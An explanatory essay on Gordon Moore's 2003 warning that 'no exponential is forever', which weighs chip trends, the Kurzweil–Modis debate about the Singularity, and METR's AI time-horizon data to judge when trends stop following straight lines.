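# "No exponential is forever": Gordon Moore's warning about extrapolating trends

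## What Moore said in 2003

Gordon Moore, the American chemist who co-founded the chip maker Intel, told an audience of chip engineers in San Francisco on February 10, 2003, that "no exponential is forever." The remark means that nothing physical can keep doubling at regular intervals forever. People now quote it against forecasts that extend a computing trend far into the future, including forecasts of very capable AI and of a technological Singularity, a predicted period when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee. Moore was talking about chips, and these words were only the first half of his remark.

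In 2003 Moore, then 74, gave the first plenary talk at the 50th anniversary of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, where engineers present new chip designs. Shiels (2003), in *Moore predicts more advances*, described the audience as the world's top chip designers and engineers. Moore had helped found Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 and Intel in 1968. He was best known for Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he put at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975.

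Moore began *No Exponential is Forever* with the general rule that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever." He then went through the industry's exponential trends one by one, asking where each might lead. On the last slide, he restated the rule as an instruction: "no exponential is forever. Your job is delaying forever."

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period, so it always takes the same time to double, called the doubling time. Moore's most dramatic example was his estimate of how many transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, the industry shipped each year. Between 1968 and 2002, that number rose about 300-million-fold to nearly 10^18, or between ten and a hundred transistors for every ant on Earth. It grew about 80 percent a year, doubling roughly every 14 months,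 or some 28 times in all.

An ordinary graph is nearly useless for such a series. At 80 percent a year, the figure five years before the end is only about a twentieth of the final one, so three decades of history would lie flat along the bottom. Moore used a semi-log plot, whose vertical axis rises by equal multiples. Each main division on his stood for ten times the one below, from 10^9 up to 10^18. Exponential growth, which adds a constant percentage each year, then appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time. The scale also makes declines look small. Moore pointed out that the slumps of 1974 and 1984–85 look like small dips on his chart of revenues, yet Intel had to shed a third of its workforce in each.

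Growth that feeds on a limited resource cannot keep up a constant percentage. Bacteria run short of food, and a new product runs short of people who have not yet bought it. The result, as the University of Leeds explains in *Logistic Growth*, is a logistic curve. This is the standard form of the S-curve, meaning growth that starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is

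X(t) = M / (1 + e^(-a(t - t0)))

Here X(t) is the quantity at time t, M is the ceiling, a sets the pace of the early growth, t0 is the date of the midpoint, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Long before t0, e^(-a(t - t0)) is so large that the 1 added to it is negligible. The formula then reduces to M × e^(a(t - t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/a. At t = t0, the exponent is zero, so the term equals 1 and X is half of M.

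That halfway point is also the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The amount added per unit of time is a × X × (1 - X/M). As X rises toward the ceiling M, the factor X grows and the factor (1 - X/M) shrinks, and their product is largest when X is half of M.

Someone watching a semi-log plot could easily miss the S-curve's inflection point. At that point, the curve is at half the level the original exponential would have reached. On a chart like Moore's, with nine tenfold divisions, that gap is less than a third of one division.

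Early data are also a poor guide to the ceiling. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), estimates made before the inflection point drift toward twice the current level, while the true ceiling is often far higher, so forecasters should treat them as a lower bound. Theodore Modis, in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), reports the same bias in curve-fitting programs, which flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. He advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. But he disagrees with those who trust no estimate made before the midpoint, citing tables he and a colleague produced that give the uncertainty of a fit according to how much of the curve the data cover and how noisy they are.

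### The trends on the slides

The table below gives the trends for which Moore supplied enough numbers to work out a pace.

| Quantity | Moore's figures | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 80-fold growth in 35 years, about 14% a year | doubles in about 5 years |
| Transistors shipped per year | 300-million-fold growth, about 80% a year | doubles in about 14 months |
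| Average price of a transistor | from about $1 to $0.0000002 | halves in about 18 months |
| Smallest feature on a chip | down by half every 6 years, lately faster | halves in 6 years, lately in 4 |
| Processor performance | up by a factor of 100,000 to a million since 1971 | doubles in about 20 months |
| Price of a lithography tool | from about $12,000 in 1968 to more than $10 million | doubles in about 3 years |

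Lithography is the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The 1968 tool price comes from an earlier talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). Tool prices double every three years, while the revenue row shows the industry's income doubling every five. If both trends continued, the industry would eventually run out of money for tools.

Most of the other limits Moore named came from shrinking. The insulating layer under the electrode that switches a transistor on and off had also become exponentially thinner. Moore's slides for *No Exponential is Forever* show it at 1.2 nanometers (billionths of a meter), only a few molecules thick. The size of atoms limits how thin the layer can get, and electrons were already leaking through it. His solution was a different insulator that passes on the electric field more strongly and so can be thicker. An experimental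 layer 3 nanometers thick had 1.6 times the capacitance, which makes a better switch, and less than a hundredth of the leakage.

Heat was the next limit. Processors already gave off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb, and the power they lost through leakage was rising even faster. "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop," Moore said. The industry's best way to reduce power had been to lower the supply voltage, because power depends on the square of the voltage. Chips had gone from 12 volts to 5, to about 3, and then lower. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, had calculated that a processor two generations ahead, with five times the clock frequency and twice the area, would draw 40 times the power at the same voltage, or 400 watts instead of 10. Holding it to 10 watts meant dropping from 3.3 volts to about half a volt. In 2003 Moore guessed that this method would reach its limit at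 around one volt, because a digital circuit has to stay above its own electrical noise.

Moore also presented the tri-gate transistor as a way to reduce leakage. Its switching electrode wraps around three sides of the silicon instead of lying on top. To address the limits of printing, he presented extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of about 13 nanometers, compared with the 193 used by production tools at the time. No material is transparent at that wavelength and even air absorbs it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors have to be more exact than those of the Hubble telescope. Moore joked that the technology would certainly keep tool prices rising exponentially.

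In the questions after his talk, Moore told a journalist that the new insulator and the tri-gate were "certainly not" enough to contain the power consumption of chips with billions of transistors (Intel's *Keynote Transcript*, Moore 2003). Circuit designers would have to find much of the power saving.

### Limits called too early

Moore admitted that he had been bad at spotting limits. He once thought printed lines could never be narrower than one micron, a thousandth of a millimeter, because that is only a couple of wavelengths of visible light. When the industry moved to ultraviolet, he lowered his limit to a quarter of a micron. "We blew through that," he said. By 2003 Intel was printing 50-nanometer lines with 193-nanometer light, which he described as "breaking the laws of Physics." He had made a similar mistake in 1995, when he could see no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18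 micron.

The insulator surprised him more. Around the time of Intel's founding, he had calculated on the back of an envelope that a layer thinner than 100 nanometers would fail. He assumed that atoms landed on the surface at random, which would probably leave pinholes in a thin film. That physics was sound enough, but manufacturers grew the oxide by a chemical reaction that builds an even layer. In 2003 the working thickness was about one-eightieth of his limit.

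Moore was also embarrassed by his forecast for feature size. He had expected the shrinking to slow down, but the time between generations had dropped from three years to two. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) explained that once companies recognized the three-year rhythm, they tried to get ahead of their competitors by beating it. The trend had become a target, which is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from chips to trends that nobody uses as a target.

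All these errors ran in the same direction as those of the curve-fitting programs. Moore also erred in the opposite direction. In 1975, a bit tongue in cheek, he had extrapolated the growth of the wafer, the silicon disk from which manufacturers cut chips, to a diameter of 57 inches in 2000. Twelve-inch wafers were only just coming into use when he spoke in 2003. He showed a mock photograph his colleagues had made of the 57-inch wafer. He wrote in 2006 that he had made some of his extrapolations just to demonstrate how ridiculous the exercise is.

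### Another decade, and no wall

Moore's forecast was optimistic despite the talk of catastrophe. His slides listed chip generations from 130 nanometers down to 30, followed by question marks, and allowed ten years, give or take two, to reach 30 by ordinary shrinking. Asked afterward about the future of his law, he said that "another decade is probably straightforward," and *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) took its headline from that remark. After that, he expected the trends to "degrade rather gracefully" instead of hitting an "abrupt wall."

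The firmest limit Moore gave that day was economic rather than physical. In the same exchange, he recalled plotting revenue against the world's gross domestic product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and extending both lines until they met in 2017. "So at that time we took over the entire economy," he said, adding that this clearly could not happen.

The word before "revenue" is missing from the recording, so it is unclear which revenue the 2017 date refers to. Moore also said that semiconductors made up about one percent of the American economy in 2003. For chip revenue to equal the whole world's output by 2017, that share would have had to grow more than a hundredfold in fourteen years. The industry would have had to outpace the economy by nearly 40 percent a year, but Moore's own chart showed its revenue growing at 14 percent a year. The missing word probably named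 something that was growing faster than the chip industry as a whole.

The version he published in 1995 projects slower growth and is easier to check. Chip revenue was about 0.1 percent of gross world product in 1986. On the same trend, it would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and 100 percent by the middle of the century. Its share would grow tenfold about every twenty years, or about 12 percent a year.

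The reasoning holds for either date. The industry cannot outgrow the world economy, so one of the lines has to bend before they cross. In 2003 Moore said the industry would bend either the curve of transistors produced, which had already been falling off gradually, or the curve of revenue. The crossing is the last possible date for a bend, which may come long before then. In 1995 Moore said he would be surprised if the industry grew to much more than one percent of world output, and his line reached one percent about 45 years before it reached 100 percent.

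### The projections of 1965 and 1975

Moore had earned his reputation by extrapolating a trend. In 1965, he drew a line through five points, the component counts of chips made between 1959 and 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*). The counts had doubled every year. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) extended the line by a decade, from about 60 components to 65,000 by 1975. He did not expect the extrapolation to be precise. He mainly wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would be the cheap way to build electronics. Later chips fell close to the line anyway.

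Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, chiefly squeezing wasted space out of the layout. He saw no obstacle to further gains from the first two for years to come. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

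Moore got the new slope nearly right but the date wrong, as the slowdown began at once. He had predicted a later date because he knew of denser memory chips in Intel's laboratory that he expected to keep the old pace going for a few years. Those chips never reached the market because stray radiation from their own packaging erased stored data. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. This was still his best forecast of a slowdown, and he based it on identifying the one factor behind the trend that was running out, not on the general truth that exponentials end.

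### The missing half

Reporters in 2003 mostly quoted both halves of the remark. Shiels did, and Glaskowsky (2003), in *Moore, Moore, and More at ISSCC*, used the wording of the final slide: "No exponential is forever, but we can delay 'forever.'" The paper in the conference proceedings also has both halves in its title, *No Exponential Is Forever: But "Forever" Can Be Delayed!* The opening slide had only the first four words, which are what people usually repeat. On their own, these words sound like a prediction that growth is about to stop, but Moore had just told the audience to expect ten more years of it.

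People began shortening the paper's title early. *Extending Moore's Law*, a page on a United States government nanotechnology site, refers readers to the paper only as "No exponential is forever." The page also attributes a doubling every 18 months to Moore's 1965 article, an error Moore had corrected in the talk: "I never said 18 months." The figure came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who had been estimating processor performance.

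## Chips after 2003 and the Singularity argument

Some of the trends on Moore's slides broke within two years of his talk. Others were still running two decades later.

| Quantity | Around 2003 | Recent figure | Course since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of a desktop processor | 3 billion cycles a second | about 6 billion at peak (2024) | stalled from 2004 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 volts | about 1 volt | stalled from the mid-2000s |
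| Transistors in a leading processor | 410 million | 208 billion, on two joined chips (2024) | doubles in about 2.3 years |
| Price of a transistor | $0.0000002 | disputed | much slower decline since about 2012 |
| Price of the most advanced lithography tool | more than $10 million | about $380 million (2024) | doubles in about 4 years |
| Chip industry revenue | $166 billion | nearly $800 billion (2025) | grows about 7% a year |

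Clock speed was the first chip trend to slow. Intel was selling a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 by the end of 2002, but in October 2004 it cancelled the 4-gigahertz version. The industry then took about twenty years to double the peak speed.

The cause was heat. A switching circuit draws power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage falls by the same proportion, V² halves, so each transistor draws half the power in half the area and the chip gets no hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out this rule in 1974. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor draws as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimeter doubles with every generation.

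The supply voltage did stop falling in the mid-2000s. Lowering it is only useful if the transistor also switches on at a lower voltage, and each 0.1 volt reduction in that threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through the transistor when it is off. Moore's guess of a limit near one volt was one of his more accurate ones, although he had expected electrical noise, not leakage, to set the limit.

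Moore did not foresee how soon growth in processor performance would slow. He told his audience that the performance curve showed "no sign of decelerating" and had, if anything, sped up. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the performance of a single processor core improved by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011, and 7 percent a year from 2011 to 2018. The doubling time rose from 20 months to more than three years, and then to about ten years.

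Transistor counts kept climbing because manufacturers could still make transistors smaller even when they could not run them faster. They used the extra transistors to add more cores working in parallel. Both inventions Moore had shown reached Intel's products, the new insulator in 2007 and the tri-gate transistor in 2012. Whether Moore's law survived depends partly on how it is defined. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, declares it over after fifty years, but the count in the table has been doubling in only a little more than the two years Moore gave in 1975.

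Cost per transistor is the least clear of the trends. By many industry estimates, it fell little after about 2012, because the higher cost of processing each new generation of wafers offset most of the savings from fitting more transistors on them. Intel disputed this for years and said its own costs were still falling.

Moore had said extreme ultraviolet lithography would be "a real challenge," eWEEK reported, and it did not enter mass production until 2018 and 2019. Until then, manufacturers extended the use of the older 193-nanometer light by printing through water and exposing the same layer several times. Tool prices have kept rising exponentially, as Moore joked they would, though somewhat more slowly than before.

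Chip revenue grew at about half its earlier rate. If it had followed the trend Moore published in 1995, it would have reached 1 percent of world output by about 2005. It reached about half a percent that year and about 0.7 percent in 2025. As Moore had expected, growth slowed long before chip revenue approached the size of the world economy.

Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially almost immediately after 2003, while transistor counts kept growing exponentially for at least twenty years. "No exponential is forever" applied equally to both, so nobody could have used it alone to predict this difference, which came from the physics of leakage current.

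### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built the best-known case for a Singularity on trends like these, and he accepted that each would end. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls a method such as shrinking transistors a "paradigm" and says each one follows an S-curve. As one levels off, money and effort go into its replacement, which is usually already used in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by then transistors were already used in portable radios.

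A series of such curves can combine into a longer exponential. Kurzweil plots 49 machines from across the twentieth century by instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. They span electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The line bends upward on a semi-log plot because the doubling time fell from three years at the start of the century to two in the middle and about one by the end. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over.

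He also answers the objection that exponentials run out of resources, which he calls "the criticism from Malthus." He agrees that they do, but calculates that a kilogram of matter, organized as well as physics allows and kept cool, could perform about 10^42 calculations per second. That is 10^26 times his estimate of 10^16 for a human brain, or about 86 doublings, so the limit lies far beyond the point where machines overtake people.

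Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected personal computers to reach the same speed by around 2020, but a graphics card costing about $700 that year managed roughly 3 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations per second, less than 1/300 of his forecast. His forecast was close for supercomputers, whose buyers could pay for more chips, but not for personal computers, where the budget was fixed. Kurzweil's argument depends on performance per dollar, so the miss counts against it, though a slower exponential would still delay his conclusion rather than overturn it.

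### Modis and the sevenfold rise

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose advice on fitting S-curves appeared earlier, reviewed Kurzweil's book when it came out and later expanded his criticism. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that everything in nature that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. It cites Moore's warning in support, slightly misquoted with "thing" in place of "quantity."

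His main argument is a calculation of how much growth can remain. Let p be the fraction of the ceiling that an S-curve has reached. The exponential that matches its early growth is by then larger than the S-curve by a factor of 1/(1 - p). The excess, as a share of the S-curve's current value, is therefore

1/(1 - p) - 1 = p/(1 - p)

At p = 0.13, the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15 percent, which Modis thinks most people would agree is too large to overlook. By that standard, a trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling. When the gap first becomes noticeable, the ceiling is 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times the current level.

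So far the calculation gives only a minimum for the remaining growth. If no gap has appeared, p could be 10 percent or a millionth of 1 percent. To set a maximum, Modis adds a second premise, based on an analogy with infant mortality. A seedling less than a tenth of the tree's final height can still be eaten by a rabbit or stepped on, and he argues that, similarly, no process below 10 percent of its ceiling can have a serious impact on society. Combining the two limits, Modis concludes in *There Will Be No Singularity* that any trend that now seems about to explode has between seven and ten times its present size left to grow.

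The premise about seedlings is false for chips. Processors with 410 million transistors had already changed offices, telephones and banking by 2003. Processors now have 208 billion, so the 2003 level was at most 0.2 percent of the eventual ceiling. Modis's example of American oil is also hard to reconcile with the premise. He dates oil's serious impact to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, but total oil production up to then was only about 7 percent of its eventual ceiling.

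Modis's chapter also shows how much a fitted ceiling depends on the period the data cover. World population from 1900 to 2009 follows an S-curve that flattens below 10 billion. The same kind of curve fitted to figures since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in 2700. He gives the larger number an uncertainty of 75 percent and says such forecasts are closer to fiction. But both curves fit their data, and their ceilings differ by a factor of more than 170.

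### Do chains saturate too?

Kurzweil had offered his chain of S-curves as an answer to this argument before Modis made it. Modis replies that a series of S-curves traces out a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists found the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the bursts together formed one large S-curve that leveled off. Growth also slows between one curve and the next, so a chain would not run smoothly up to a Singularity.

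Modis estimates how far along a chain is from how long its individual curves last. They last longest near the middle of the large curve and get shorter toward either end. If someone loading computer boxes onto trucks notices the product names changing three times as often as they used to, they can conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Modis applied this method to Microsoft Windows. The longest gap between versions had followed Windows XP, and the next versions lasted a little over half as long, so he judged Windows to be 70 to 80 percent finished and expected it to end by the late 2020s. Then Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had, so XP did not mark the midpoint as he had supposed.

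In a rebuttal printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that most of the examples were irrelevant to his thesis because car accidents, AIDS deaths and national income are not information technologies. He argued that the number of transistors on a chip belongs to one paradigm, and that the measure that matters is calculations per second per dollar, whose growth had not slowed. He added that software had improved too. One planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

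Despite their tone, Modis and Kurzweil agree that the large curve has a ceiling. Modis puts it within a factor of ten of the present, while Kurzweil puts it trillions of times higher. Data from the early part of an S-curve cannot show which estimate is right. Kurzweil at least derives his from the physics of computation, but a physical maximum does not mean engineers will get anywhere near it.

### Modis's forecasts against the record

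Modis also made numerical predictions. He drew an S-curve for transistors per Intel processor that levels off by the late 2020s, on a chart whose scale ends at 10 billion. The date was an assumption he imposed on the fit and called conservative, so the height of the curve is a better test of his forecast. Modis reasoned that three more generations of chips, each adding less than the one before, would raise the count less than eightfold. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling below 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. The comparison is rough because the M1 Max includes graphics circuits that the older Intel chips lacked, but the leading chips have exceeded his figure by so much that those circuits hardly matter.

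He was further off on the internet. He thought use had already hit its ceiling at 72 percent of Americans and would stop near 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to climb from 18 percent to 33 percent within ten years. Growth would then be slow for a decade or so while poorer countries built networks and schools, and a new S-curve would follow.

The pause did not happen. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, about 5.5 billion people, or 68 percent of the world, were online in 2024. More than 90 percent of people in the United States and the European Union now use the internet. In the rest of the world, about 65 percent do, twice the ceiling he gave.

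One of Modis's older forecasts, of AIDS deaths in the United States, was accurate. Using data up to 1988, when many people expected AIDS to keep growing exponentially, he projected that it would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the 1990s. It had done so by 1995, and new drugs then brought the number down. The AIDS data covered a larger part of the growth curve than the data behind his failed forecasts. In those cases growth still looked exponential, and he estimated the ceiling by other means. Like Moore's one-micron limit, the failed forecasts underestimated how far the trend would go.

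### What Moore thought of the Singularity

In June 2008, *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, included short statements from Moore and other well-known technologists alongside Zorpette and Horgan (2008). Moore called himself a skeptic and thought the Singularity unlikely, "at least for a long time," though he added that he didn't know why he felt that way.

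Moore suggested a reason for his doubt that had nothing to do with exponentials. Human evolution, he said, had produced much more than intellect. People can use their fingers and the rest of their bodies, and he could not see machines matching all of that, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans." His doubt was about robots, and he left open the possibility that machines would think better than people, the part of the Singularity that most alarms or excites its followers.

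*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a 2010 Stanford University student project, reports that Moore based his view on the complexity of the human brain, but his published statement does not mention the brain.

Another contributor to the report, Palm Computing founder Jeff Hawkins, did make the argument people now attach to Moore's name. He said that exponential growth needs exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, which are always limited, and that intelligent machines would be no exception. He concluded that there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. In the same statement, he predicted that people would build machines more intelligent than humans, and that this might happen quickly.

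### Where the ceiling lies, and how fast machines could reach it

Hawkins could hold both views because growth could pass the human level before reaching its limit. Moore's warning counts against anyone who extends a hardware curve forever or infers infinite intelligence from a graph, but it doesn't indicate how high the limit is. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the Singularity, asked a more useful question in his comment on Modis's chapter: how much computation and software would it take to exceed human intelligence, and will progress get that far?

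Growth curves for chips don't show how much computing the brain does or whether matching it would produce intelligence. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom Zorpette and Horgan quote, suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, in which case the usual estimates of its power could be too low by several factors of ten. If he is right, chips would have to improve more than those estimates imply to match the brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in the same report that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem by itself. Both objections concern what intelligence requires, so someone could accept either one and still believe that chips will improve for another century.

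Another argument for the Singularity does not start from a trend. In 1965, the year of Moore's first projection, the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Surf Wiki's *Technological singularity* summarizes the result as an "intelligence explosion," in which each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

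Suppose that the first such machine takes two years to design its successor, and that each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 4 years. Moore's rule implies only that a physical limit would cut the series short. But ten generations would fit into just under 4 years, and a limit that stopped the process at the tenth would come too late to prevent any harm done by the third.

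Good's argument is weakest in assuming that each step gets quicker. Each generation may face a harder design problem than the last, and Hawkins argued that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time however clever the designer is. Chips have had a mild version of this feedback loop for decades, since engineers use computers to design the next computers, and Kurzweil counts this among the causes of exponential growth. It probably helped raise transistor counts, but it did not keep clock speeds rising, because better design tools could not stop current from leaking through transistors that were switched off.

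## AI time horizons and the rule of trusting straight lines

Chip curves show how much computing a machine can do, not which problems it can solve. The best-known graph of AI ability comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On a semi-log plot, the points have followed a fairly straight line since 2019, with an upward bend around 2024.

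### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each AI model tries the task six times, and a program scores the results.

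Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's record:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, the model would complete a fifth of the tasks four times as long as its horizon and four-fifths of those a quarter as long. METR also publishes the 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter than h. The curve has the same logistic shape as the S-curves of growth, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length, not whether progress will level off.

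A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

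### A line that bent upward

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2 could do two-second tasks in February 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour in February 2025, an increase of nearly 11 doublings in six years.

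In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. It was still 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 for those released since 2024. The new tasks account for some of the change, as the old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

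If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more capable people, which could change the doubling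 time too.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a slowdown fits METR's data just as well. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

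The paper does not state the curve's ceiling, but the data allow a good estimate. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The curve passes close to both, so its value at the inflection point in early June was about 100 minutes. The ceiling is twice that, roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

METR had already published a higher estimate in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, although the confidence interval went as low as 110. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives as about 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is about eight times the ceiling. METR's changes to its task set make this comparison rough, but the January change raised GPT-5's horizon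 by only 55 percent.

The low ceiling came largely from fitting the curve to raw minutes instead of their logarithms. The fit minimizes the sum of the squared errors. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 60 but add less than 4 to that sum. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10 percent would add about 300. With logarithms, the GPT-2 error would count more than 1,800 times as much as the Codex-Max error.

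The shape of the fitted curve therefore depends on the last few models. The four longest horizons in the data rose from 94 to 173 minutes in seven months, which looks roughly straight on an ordinary graph. An S-curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit put the inflection there. But an exponential also looks nearly straight over less than one doubling.

Ge and colleagues also tried a second model, in which two S-curves multiply each other:

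horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from general training, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The constants c1 and c2 set the size of each contribution. The fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off. By then, measured horizons had passed both the forecast and the exponential. Doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 gives between five and six hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February 2026.

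The paper proves that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last inflection point and then flattens. In the simplified version behind the proof, the percentage growth rate can never rise, because it is the sum of the factors' growth rates, and each of those falls as its factor nears its ceiling. METR's line became steeper, which in this model requires a new factor, such as reasoning in 2024. This is Kurzweil's chain of S-curves again, and the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of that size arrives, a question Ge and colleagues leave to others.

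They presented their analysis as a "plausible alternative," said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and acknowledged that comparing fits made in different units was unfair. They said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. Estimates of a ceiling from early data are fragile too, which is one of METR's reasons for not using an S-curve, and an inflection point dated to the day deserves the same caution.

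### The straight-line rule

The opposing rule of thumb is to expect a trend that has been straight on a semi-log plot to continue unless there is a specific reason to think it won't. METR researcher Joel Becker, in *Straight lines on graphs* (2026), writes that people rarely adopt this rule because of an argument, but rather after noticing that the line predicted better than their own guesses. He also applies the rule across skills. AI may be far better at programming than at writing, but he starts by assuming that both improve at a similar rate, doubling every three to seven months. He doesn't believe this assumption literally, and he offers the essay as an illustration, not as proof.

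In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander collects forecasts that predicted trends would level off too early. The World Energy Outlook, an annual energy forecast, repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling. Alexander ranks the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first among his examples because the next AI model's result was far above it.

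Alexander also gives a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Processor clock speed is another straight-line trend that ended. Alexander chose his other examples to show forecasters predicting a plateau too early, so they show that this mistake is common but not that straight lines usually continue.

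The rule also requires choosing which line to extend. The table starts several lines at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025 and extends them 21 months, to November 2026.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | none, levels off | about 3 hours |
| METR's trend as of March 2025 | 7 months | 8 hours |
| METR's January 2026 trend, models since 2023 | 131 days | about 29 hours |
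| METR's January 2026 trend, models since 2024 | 89 days | about 145 hours |
| Measured, on new tasks | | up to 27 hours |

Every straight line came closer than the S-curve, which was too low by a factor of about eight. The steepest line was the worst of the three, and it was too high by a factor of about five. The closest line was neither the original trend nor the most recent one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, accepted the faster pace but predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, would soon take up a large share of computing budgets and could not keep growing as quickly. The November figures don't show a return to that pace yet.

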